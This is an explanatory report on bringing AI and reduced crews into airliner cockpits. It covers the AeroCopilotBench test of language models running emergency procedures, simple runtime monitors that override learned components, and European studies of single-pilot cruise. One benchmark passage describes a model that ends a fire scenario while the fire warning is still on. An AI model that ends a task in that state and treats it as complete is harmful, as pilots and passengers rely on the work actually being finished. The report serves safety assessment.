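The levels don't measure how much harm an error could do. A Level 1B system that ranks a closed airport first may be more dangerous than a Level 2A system that adjusts the cabin temperature. The boundary between levels also depends on how people behave. If pilots accept nearly every recommendation, a Level 1B system determines most of the decisions, although the pilots formally make them all. EASA recognises this problem in its paper, warning that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and telling authorities to ask whether the human's role is realistic when things go wrong.

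### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. EASA says they respond to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, which also covers other industries. A manufacturer would need evidence that the system works safely within declared conditions and that the training data represent those conditions. It would also have to explain the system's limits to users and define a workable role for them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of the rulemaking. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but leaves generative AI, including language models, for later.

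The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the decision on the general rules for 2027.

In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance on Level 3 and on two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Comments were due by 12 August. In late 2026 a manufacturer could therefore see what EASA was likely to ask for, but could not yet show compliance with a final rule.

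The US regulator, the FAA, published its first AI roadmap in 2024. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that it gives no dates, whereas EASA, in its own roadmap, anticipates pilot assistance and human–AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually and, as Airways reports, to treat it as a tool rather than a person so that accountability stays clear.

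The FAA distinguishes between *learned* and *learning* AI. A learned system stops changing before it enters service, so engineers can test the version that will fly. A learning system keeps adjusting itself in service, so earlier tests may not describe its current behaviour. The usual assurance methods leave gaps even for learned systems. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, also finds uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

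Manufacturers also need an agreed process for producing the evidence. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, have been developing one together since 2019. The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE planned a separate report on human factors for the end of 2026 and one on reinforcement learning for mid-2027. On that schedule, manufacturers would get the process for building the equipment before the report on how people will work with it.

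### Language models as the pilot monitoring

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly on text, and developers can let it operate other software as well as write. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring, reading the instruments and operating the switches and levers while the pilot flying controlled the flight path.

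The researchers built 73 tasks from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The tasks included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend. A model could switch off a fuel pump but could not declare a fire extinguished. The simulated fire went out only after the model met the necessary conditions.

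A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal without ever breaking a safety constraint. For example, a run failed if the model opened the cabin vents during a fire, even if it closed them again. The simulator carried out unsafe commands without flagging them as unsafe. Each of 12 models attempted every task three times, for a total of 219 runs per model.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks completed successfully all three times | Runs without a safety violation |
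|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 85.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 77.2% |
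| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as securing a failed engine, but left other required steps undone. The second model in the table broke a safety constraint in only one of its 219 runs but failed to finish the task in about 40 per cent of them, so an assessor who counted only dangerous actions would rate it too highly.

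The models were also inconsistent. In 31 per cent of model-task combinations, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps they left out in failed runs were ones they had carried out in another run of the same task. A pilot working with such a model could not learn which step to watch for.

An electrical fire in the Cessna shows how one omission could lead to further errors. The model deepseek-v4-pro switched off nearly everything the handbook required and used the extinguisher, but it left the standby battery armed because the battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation", so the fire kept burning. The model checked the warnings five more times, and the fire warning was still on each time. It treated the light as something that might need a reset, opened the vents, restored electrical power and ended the run.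 Nine of the 12 models never succeeded at any of the ten electrical fire tasks.

Some mistakes came from plausible reasoning that more than one model shared. The researchers examined the failures of four models that returned their reasoning as text. When an engine caught fire on the Piper, three of the four closed the cowl flap, a cooling vent on the engine, to starve the fire of air, although the handbook requires the pilot to open it. The researchers found shared reasons like this in four groups of scenarios, which contained 20 tasks in total. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80 per cent on 20 others that were equally hard for the weakest models.

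If a designer uses one language model to check another, both can fail together for a shared reason, like the generator control units beneath the galley sink. Their agreement would then make the wrong action look better supported.

Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answered about as accurately as deepseek-v4-pro but succeeded in less than half as many of the cockpit runs, so knowing the facts was evidently not enough to carry out a procedure.

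The scores probably understate what these models could do with better support, because they had neither the emergency procedures nor a checklist, both of which a real pilot monitoring would normally have. Newer models have since appeared. The kinds of failure are therefore more useful to a planner than the exact ranking.

### What a cockpit without a pilot can't show

The pilot flying in AeroCopilotBench gives one instruction at the start and never intervenes. AeroCopilotBench also told the models not to ask the captain clarifying questions. In a real cockpit, the two pilots would normally confirm together which engine had failed before shutting it down. The test can't show whether the captain would stop a model from opening the vents during a fire or be persuaded by a sensible-sounding reason.

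It also covers only part of the pilot monitoring's job. The simulated pilot flying makes no errors for the model to catch, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could replace a human's cross-checks.

The simulated cockpit also does not run in real time. It changes only when the model operates a control, so a fire does not get worse while the model computes its next step. GPT-5.6-sol made about 51 calls per run to the cockpit's tools and information services. A supervising pilot would have to follow that activity while flying an aircraft in an emergency, and this test does not show how many of the model's errors the pilot would catch.

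### What pilots do with advice

The European project JARVIS is already developing digital assistants for cockpits, control centres and airports. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues held a 25-minute workshop with 20 of its managers and developers, who raised questions such as how to make users trust the assistant and whether it should be a teammate or just a tool. The researchers concluded that current automation is not advanced enough for effective teaming. The workshop gathered participants' concerns but did not study how pilots respond to the assistant.

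In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues studied how 32 professional pilots handled diversions. They compared a tool that recommended airports with one that gave continuous support by helping pilots keep track of their options before a diversion became necessary. Pilots decided faster when they had both. Continuous support also helped them consider factors the tool did not account for, and their comments suggested that they valued quick access to information more than a recommendation. A planner could use this result to choose between designs, but would still have to measure how often pilots follow a bad recommendation.

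Explanations may not help people assess an automated agent. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues review experiments in which telling people more about an agent's reasoning did not necessarily improve the outcome. In another study, people rated systems as more trustworthy if they found them easier to understand. But a clear explanation can be wrong, as "Close the cowl flap to starve the fire of oxygen" is for the Piper. An explanation also need not describe how the system reached its answer.

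In September 2026 EASA selected a cockpit assistant called FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists in a competition. Its developer, Kairós, told prospective users that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Ryan reports that Kairós intends the software to make its reasoning traceable, which would help a pilot who has the time and knowledge to question it. A fair test would give pilots both correct advice and persuasive but wrong advice, and measure how often they reject each.

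### Limiting where the learned part works

Restricting the conditions in which a learned system may operate can make it easier to assess. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. For a runway-finding network, they might be daylight, no snow and at least five kilometres of visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain also guides developers in choosing the training data. If the domain includes wet runways, the data must include them too.

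A narrower domain is easier to cover with data and tests, but somebody has to notice when the aircraft leaves it. If the visibility varies between four and six kilometres, the function may switch off and on several times during one approach. The pilots have to keep track of each mode change, and control may return to them just as the weather gets worse. The list of conditions can also omit something that matters. For example, an aircraft could be within every stated limit and still encounter runway markings unlike any in the training data.

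### Putting a simple monitor in charge

Another option is to let a simpler program, called a monitor, override the learned part. The monitor checks each command, or the aircraft's predicted path, against a few fixed limits. If the learned part is about to exceed one, the monitor switches to a backup that engineers can analyse in the usual way. They can then prove that the aircraft stays within the limits without having to explain every output of the learned part, as long as the sensors and the backup work.

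The monitor has to act while there is still time to recover. Suppose an aircraft flies towards a ridge at 100 metres per second. If the monitor needs one second to react and the backup needs 12 seconds to climb clear, the monitor has to step in at least 1,300 metres from the ridge. Stepping in at 3,000 metres would leave more room for error but would also interrupt many safe manoeuvres.

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can specify. It can compare altitude with a terrain map, but it can't easily judge whether a diversion is wise. In AeroCopilotBench, the model completed the task but broke a safety constraint in only 20 of the 1,604 failed runs. Blocking unsafe commands might have made those runs succeed. The other 1,584 were incomplete, and a monitor that only blocks commands doesn't carry out missing steps. Such a monitor would still have prevented harmful actions in many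 of the incomplete runs, and a refusal might have prompted some models to correct themselves.

Adding a monitor also creates a third agent that can control the aircraft. If the monitor takes over, the pilot has to work out whether it or the learned part is now flying, and which of them is right. A pilot who trusts the monitor may watch the learned part less closely. Even simple logic can be wrong for the situation, as the A320's lock-out was at Warsaw. If the monitor and the network share a faulty sensor, the monitor may override a correct command or let a dangerous one through.

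Designers therefore need to give the monitor its own source of information where they can. EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A busy pilot glancing at a recommendation probably would not meet that standard.

### Extending STPA to the training process

The causes that STPA is used to find may lie in a learned system's development, long before the flight. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied the method to such systems. Only two of them modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.

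Qi and colleagues' version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. An analyst can then ask the usual four questions about the developers' actions. For a runway-finding network, unsafe actions might include leaving out images of snow, stopping training too soon or releasing a new version before testing it with pilots. Requirements to prevent these actions are easy to write, because a named person or team can carry them out.

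DeepSTPA also looks for causes inside the network by dividing it into its layers, the successive stages of calculation. This step seems less useful for setting requirements. An analyst can ask what happens if a layer passes on the wrong features, but usually nobody has specified the right ones. The researchers demonstrated the method on automatic emergency braking for cars and compared it with an earlier STPA of such a system. They reasoned that modelling more control actions could reveal more hazards. That is plausible, but finding more hazards doesn't show that the extra ones matter.

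The wider diagram does show an interaction that analyzing the cockpit alone would miss. Pilots report errors, developers retrain the network, and the airline installs the new version. The new version may correct those errors but make different ones, so a pilot who learned to distrust the old version at dusk may now be watching at the wrong time. The network is still a learned system under the FAA's distinction, because it doesn't change in service between updates. But each update can change the pilot's job, and the catch rate measured with the old version may no longer apply.

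## Judging a whole transfer: replacing the second pilot during cruise

Duty-time rules limit how long a crew of two pilots may fly. On longer routes, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a crew of two could fly some of these routes. During cruise, one pilot would rest for up to two and a half hours while the other flew alone, and then they could swap.

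The second pilot does many jobs. Some would pass to the pilot who stays awake, some would pass to automation, and some might go undone. A regulator therefore has to judge the whole arrangement. The usual test is an equivalent level of safety, which means the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, applied this test to eMCO between 2022 and 2025 in an EU-funded study for EASA. They reviewed research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Zon and Roelen (2025) combine the results in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

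### Comparing 25 scenarios

The researchers first described how two pilots fly today, grouping the work into four tasks: coordinating the flight with people outside the cockpit, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path, and dealing with contingencies. They then went through 25 scenarios and asked what would change if one pilot were resting.

Today's flights sometimes have only one alert pilot at the controls. Under European guidance, one pilot can nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully, and pilots also leave the cockpit to use the lavatory. Extended minimum-crew operations would make these periods longer and a planned part of the flight. The fair baseline is therefore today's mix of two pilots and, occasionally, one.

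These are some of the changes the researchers identified:

| Scenario | What changes with one pilot at the controls |
|---|---|
| A controller calls | One person flies, navigates and talks, and nobody else hears the instruction |
| The speed changes unexpectedly | The pilot has to react at once, with no colleague to check the diagnosis |
| The autopilot flies a collision-avoidance manoeuvre | The pilot has to deal with the surprise alone |
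| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | The resting pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand and put on an oxygen mask |
| A passenger becomes violent | The resting pilot may be unable to get back into the cockpit |
| An engine fails | The lone pilot has to identify the failed engine and carry out the procedure without a cross-check |

Some of the losses were small. For example, a resting pilot no longer overhears other crews on the radio, but earlier research had found that overhearing them does little for pilots' awareness during cruise. A written record of the controllers' messages could be more useful to a pilot who has just woken up.

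The lone pilot also has the new task of briefing the other pilot at each handover. If a fault cuts the other pilot's rest short, the lone pilot has to give this briefing while dealing with the fault, to a colleague who may still be half asleep.

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety in ten of the 25 scenarios would require a system or procedure to support or replace the second pilot's cross-check. The comparison shows that all ten depend on the same missing function, which a planner might overlook when examining engine failures, fuel leaks and bad weather separately. But it doesn't include probabilities, so it can't show whether a benefit in one scenario would make up for a loss in another.

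### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on tests of nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. In every run, the captain rested while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone.

In the first scenario, a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported that a passenger felt dizzy. Ten minutes later the passenger was unconscious. The passenger then seemed to recover, but finally needed to reach a hospital urgently. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. In the second scenario, a flight between Munich and San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated. When the captain returned to the cockpit, a second began to lose fluid.

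The lone pilot could call the captain back at any time. The captain returned within a few minutes but was supposed to only watch and listen to a briefing until 15 minutes after the call. The 15 minutes represented the time needed to recover from sleep.

All nine lone pilots called the captain after the hydraulic warning, which was on their list of reasons to end the rest period. The sick passenger was less clear-cut. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, and the other five waited until they had to divert. In the debriefings, nearly all the pilots mentioned the social pressure not to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without a good reason.

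In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the airport. Counting only decisions made before the captain was back in the seat, the figures are six and two. One of the four original choices was a clear error. The pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and realised this only while explaining the decision to the captain. The crew then diverted to Faro.

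The second pilot's involvement also led to other changes, but whether these improved the decisions is harder to judge. After the hydraulic failures, two of these changes sent the aircraft to London, about an hour further away, although the cockpit display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Three crews had left the thrust reversers out of their landing calculation, so they needed more than 3,400 metres of runway, which ruled out the nearer airports. The researchers could not establish whether the crews left them out by mistake or out of deliberate caution.

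The returning captains could also miss information, and one initially chose Lisbon because he had not seen the notice about the airport. The captains still tended to rate their own awareness of the situation higher than the lone pilots rated theirs. These ratings are weak evidence that the captains had caught up, because people can't account for information they don't know they missed.

One pilot flying alone disconnected the autopilot by mistake seconds after the first hydraulic failure. A warning alerted him, and he reconnected it at once. He blamed the mistake on the high workload. A second pilot might have noticed it before the warning, but in this case the warning was enough for him to correct it.

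Pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. The table gives the median rating for the pilots who flew alone, first for the period until the captain was back on duty and then for the rest of the run.

| Scenario | Before the captain was back on duty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Hydraulic failures | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the medians. During the hydraulic failures, two pilots flying alone gave the maximum rating of 10 and two gave 0. All nine switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, and several pilots credited the A350's clear instructions and the autopilot, which kept working. They expected the same failures to be much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

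The ratings probably also understate how demanding it would have been to work alone for the full 15 minutes. Captains broke the recovery rule in 11 of the 18 runs, five times with the sick passenger and six times with the hydraulic failures, by entering data, calculating landing distances or joining in the decision. Pilots called the rule artificial, and a captain who is responsible for the aircraft would understandably not sit still during an emergency. A safety case that relies on this rule would therefore assume behaviour that most of these captains did not show, even in a simulator.

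Niedermeier and Buch state that nine crews are too few to support any probabilities, and there are other reasons not to treat four changed decisions out of eight as an error rate. The researchers chose the scenarios to make decisions difficult, and no ordinary two-pilot crews flew them for comparison. The captains also rested in a briefing room or coffee bar and did not sleep. The trial is still good evidence of how a lone pilot's decisions can go wrong and how a briefing can correct them.

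### An engine fire after a nap

A second experiment, in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, included real sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) wanted ten crews to fly twice each, but after ten months of recruiting, only five had agreed to take part, once each (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*).

The pilots arrived at three in the morning after sleeping less than four hours on average. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. In three crews, the first officer's rest ended after 67 minutes, when the crew learned that the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer rested for the planned two and a half hours, and the same fire broke out 40 minutes after the rest ended.

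| Average time after the fire started | Rest cut short (three crews) | Rest completed (two crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the engine fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Released the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Cleared the fire warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The researchers found no performance difference in the urgent steps. One crew took 11 minutes to clear the warning, which accounts for most of the gap in the last row, but the researchers don't regard that step as time-critical. However, one of the three first officers whose rest had ended early did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' work and checked himself as best he could. His crew put out the fire, but without the cross-check that waking the first officer was supposed to restore.

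There were only three crews in one group and two in the other, so even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. The conditions were also favourable in some ways, because the first officers with usable recordings woke from light sleep and had already got up in response to the news about the airport before the fire started. Fischer and colleagues add that sleepiness usually affects accuracy more than speed, but they mainly measured speed. Someone who has just woken up may follow a fire checklist promptly but still choose an airport badly.

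Crews whose rest had ended early said it was hard to work together again. The first officer was still waking up and had missed more than an hour of the flight. One captain slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up, which would be considerate on a quiet flight but might be dangerous in a more urgent emergency.

Four of the five captains also reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They moved around and called the cabin less than they wanted to, to avoid waking the first officer. They also had no coffee or food, which pilots would normally use to stay awake. The experiment had no comparison crew that stayed together throughout, so it can't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone rather than from the early start. But it raises the possibility that a tired captain would have to hand over to a first officer who is not yet fully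 awake.

### Noticing that a pilot is incapacitated

A pilot can become incapacitated suddenly, for example from a heart attack, or gradually and less obviously, from illness or fatigue. In a 1971 experiment that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice. The average was about 90 seconds, which Zon and Roelen use as the standard a replacement should meet.

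None of the available replacements for the second pilot can reliably detect when the remaining pilot is unfit to fly. A camera can measure how often the eyes close, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Electrodes are more intrusive, and the researchers doubt that pilots would accept them. Software can look for unusual inputs, but a pilot may have no reason to touch anything for long periods of cruise. A device could require the pilot to press a button every few minutes, as on some trains, but a drowsy pilot might still manage that. A second pilot can notice pale skin or a confused answer and then ask a question.

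Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average delay before the next check would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as the 90 seconds. Cabin crew might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

A detector also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone pilot collapses once in a million hours and the detector gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. The detector would then give 1,000 false alarms for every real collapse. Each would wake the resting pilot, and crews might soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

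The medical standard for pilots also assumes that there are two of them. Under what aviation doctors call the 1 per cent rule, a pilot may fly with a risk of incapacitation of up to 1 per cent a year, or about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that only about a tenth of flying time is critical, mainly around take-off and landing, and that the other pilot will fail to take over safely only once in 100 times. Multiplying these figures gives one accident in a billion hours.

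This calculation changes if the other pilot is asleep, because a collapse during cruise could then also become critical. Simons (2025) warns that sudden loss of consciousness might be a catastrophic failure condition, since the collapsing pilot might be unable to wake the other. If an unnoticed collapse would eventually destroy the aircraft, the detector, the automation and the woken pilot together would have to succeed 999 times out of 1,000 to keep the accident rate at one per billion hours. Better medical examinations alone can't solve the problem because doctors could not have predicted more than half of all incapacitations, according to Zon and Roelen.

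*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives American figures on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. In all 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely. Another 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of a second pilot, because they come from accident data, which may leave out lone pilots who recovered in time. They also predate automatic landing systems for small aircraft.

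Milder problems are much more common. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many answers seem to have been about fatigue. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate accident risk, but it suggests that pilots monitor each other's condition far more often than the rate of medical emergencies would indicate.

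In February 2024 a Lufthansa first officer lost consciousness while the captain was in the lavatory. Dubois reports in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says* that the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control. It stayed safe, so a pilot can collapse unnoticed in cruise without causing an immediate accident. But the captain was awake and planned to come straight back, unlike a pilot starting a two-hour sleep.

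### Waking up, and checking one's own work

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor thinking just after waking. Zon and Roelen found studies in which it lasted up to 35 minutes, although it weakens over that time and varies from person to person. Noise or washing one's face might shorten it, but the researchers want more evidence that either works for flight crews.

Some pilots in the A350 trial suggested letting the woken pilot decide when they are fit to fly, but people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and tend to overestimate what they can do. A fixed waiting time avoids this problem but leaves the other pilot alone for longer, and captains may ignore it. Zon and Roelen instead call for guidelines on which information and decisions a newly woken pilot can safely handle. For example, an airline might let the pilot read a checklist aloud after two minutes but not choose an airport.

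A rest period could also end early because the pilot flying alone needs the lavatory. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between lavatory breaks on average, while a period alone could last two and a half hours. If the pilot can't wait, the resting pilot may have to take the controls a minute after waking.

Even if both pilots stayed healthy and well rested, the pilot flying alone would have no colleague to cross-check their work. Equipment can check some predictable actions, such as whether the pilot is about to shut down the engine that is on fire. It is less able to check a decision that involves weather, fuel and a sick passenger, and the written record of who checks what today can never be complete. Pilots can check their own work, as those in the A350 trial did by reading their checklists aloud. But the pilot who overlooked the closure of Lisbon would probably have checked the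 decision while still believing Lisbon was open. Zon and Roelen had found no technology or procedure that made up for the missing colleague.

### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that eMCO is unsafe, or estimate how many more accidents it would cause. eMCO could be safe even though no one can yet prove it, but a regulator who has to protect passengers can reasonably require proof from those who want the change.

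EASA qualified the conclusion by saying that it took the current cockpit design as its reference. Manufacturers, however, propose to leave one pilot alone only in a cockpit with new equipment. They did not give the researchers details of how this equipment would detect incapacitation or support handovers, so the researchers could not assess whether it would work. The result would have to be "not demonstrated" even if one of these systems was excellent.

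The conclusion does not depend only on the small simulator trials. Even if all nine crews had flown perfectly, there would still have been no proven way to detect an incapacitated pilot as quickly as a colleague does. The trials mainly show what a future safety case could not promise without better evidence. For example, it could not promise that the captain would help promptly, because one captain waited 15 minutes.

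### NASA's comparison of crews

NASA and the FAA had earlier made the direct comparison that the European trials lacked. In *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017), Bailey and colleagues had 18 airline crews (36 pilots) fly a Boeing 737-800 simulator over two days each. The crews flew normal flights and flights with failures such as unreliable airspeed. Some flights had two pilots throughout, some had one pilot resting when the trouble began, and some had a single pilot.

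Single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and they rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. The pilots still overcame the failures in all three arrangements with the cockpit equipment of the time.

Both sides of the debate can use this result. It shows that one trained pilot can often cope with a serious failure in an ordinary airliner. But counting safe landings is a crude measure, because it misses whether the pilot had enough attention to spare to cope with a second problem. Eighteen crews are also too few to establish the very high success rate that an airline needs. The NASA experiment therefore gives good evidence that losing a pilot increases the remaining pilot's workload, but it can't show how many accidents the extra workload would lead to.

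### The manufacturers' case and the unions' case

The manufacturers first point to how much modern aircraft already do. An A350 can fly its own collision-avoidance manoeuvres, and its systems guide pilots through a failure step by step. During a quiet cruise, two pilots may have too little work between them. If one can sleep properly, the crew might be fresher for the landing, which is riskier than cruise. In the A320 experiment, the two first officers who completed the rest slept for 99 minutes on average, but only one was clearly less tired than the captain afterwards.

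Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise a 2022 presentation in which Airbus set out seven aims for the design of an eMCO aircraft. The aircraft should deal with incapacitation and drowsiness, simplify the pilot's work, help more with failures, cope better with abnormal events, reduce the risk of error, preserve the pilot's role and allow a safe lavatory break. These aims closely match the gaps the researchers found, so Airbus evidently knew what it had to solve, but the list isn't evidence that a design achieves them.

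The concept also has an economic purpose, which is to reduce the number of pilots on long flights. A project on reduced crews listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, cites growing demand for pilots and rising workloads. Zon and Roelen, however, expect little saving unless regulators also lengthen the permitted duty time. If regulators did so, waking a colleague early could leave the crew without enough permitted time to reach the destination. That would be expensive, so the pilot who most needed help would have a reason not to ask for it.

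Pilots' unions see the second pilot as a safeguard that no equipment has matched. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), published by the North American pilots' union ALPA, calls for a new way of assessing incapacitation risk before large aircraft use eMCO. The international federation IFALPA welcomed the European results. A statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* calls them "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict".

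Both descriptions are fair. The study supported the unions' concerns about incapacitation, cross-checks and sleep, but it did not settle whether better equipment could address them. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but neither interest makes their technical arguments wrong. Airline pilots also have direct experience of how often a colleague catches a mistake.

Both sides took part in the study. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among those consulted, along with pilots' and controllers' federations, airlines and regulators. Because the topic was so sensitive, the project avoided public conferences, and only 28 people attended its final online event, originally planned as public. This may have helped participants speak freely, but the manufacturers still did not share the details the researchers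 needed most.

### One pilot from take-off to landing

In single-pilot operations, there is no resting second pilot to wake if the pilot collapses. This can happen even just before touchdown, so detection would have to be almost instant and something else would have to land the aircraft. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that the aircraft would therefore need to be able to fly almost autonomously. The pilot would spend most of the flight monitoring it but would have to be ready to make difficult decisions at any moment.

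Small jets already fly with one pilot, and some small aircraft can land themselves in an emergency. That experience is useful, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for large airliners, partly because fewer people are on board. Flying today's airliners the same way would therefore not meet the test of equivalence.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also considered who or what might replace the second pilot:

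- A trained member of the cabin crew could take over in an emergency, but would need to keep in practice and be on every flight, including cargo flights.
- Automation could do the second pilot's work, but it can't yet match a human's judgement in an unfamiliar emergency.
- A pilot on the ground could watch several flights and help when one of them has a problem. This depends on a secure and reliable radio link, and the ground pilot might have to understand an emergency after hours of boredom.
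- A pilot on the ground could assist a single flight from start to finish, but the airline would then still be paying for two pilots.

The ground pilot who watches several flights would, like the resting captain, come to a problem late and without knowing its history. A storm that closes an airport could also affect several of the flights at once. The researchers concluded that at least the problems of incapacitation, inactivity, cross-checking and ground support must be solved before single-pilot airliners could be as safe as two-pilot ones.

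### Where rulemaking stands

European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners, and US airline rules also set a minimum of two. EASA had opened a rulemaking task for eMCO but changed direction after the study. Its 2025 safety plan prioritizes a "Smart Cockpit", with equipment that reduces workload and monitors how alert the pilots are. Under that plan, European rulemaking in late 2026 is about equipment that airlines would first use with two pilots at the controls. EASA would consider smaller crews, including one pilot during cruise, only in the longer term, if experience showed that the technology improved safety.

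With this order, the other pilot can say whether a monitor is right when it reports that a pilot is drowsy, so airlines can measure missed cases and false alarms without relying on the monitor. Passengers would also benefit from any improvement, even if eMCO were never introduced.

But thousands of successful flights with two pilots would not show how one pilot copes alone. A second pilot may correct a mistake before the equipment has to, or keep a tired colleague awake by talking. Before approving eMCO, EASA would still need trials in which one pilot really sleeps while the other works alone for two and a half hours, and in which ordinary two-pilot crews face the same emergencies for comparison.

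## Checking the effects in service

Some effects of a transfer appear only after airlines start using the equipment. Pilots change their habits as they get used to it, airlines train them in different ways, and flights run into combinations of weather and faults that nobody tested in the simulator. Rare problems may take millions of flights to appear.

### Where the data come from

Airlines routinely use software to search recorded data from ordinary flights for events such as a late landing or a sudden change of speed. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an article in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, notes that these programmes can capture close to 100 per cent of flights and track how often pilots use full automation. An airline could therefore see that pilots were flying manually less often before an emergency exposed their loss of skill. But the data don't show why pilots acted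 as they did. If a pilot switches off a new automatic function, the recording may look the same whether the pilot had caught an error or misunderstood a correct action.

Voluntary reports can show why an event happened. In the United States, pilots can send them to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them, so a pilot can describe a mistake without being identified to the regulator. But reports can be incomplete, as the Lion Air captain's was after the flight to Jakarta. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a problem is, because it rises when the problem becomes well known.

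Observers in the cockpit can see a skipped cross-check that the data doesn't show and the crew wouldn't think to report. But they can watch only a small sample of flights, and crews may take more care when someone is watching.

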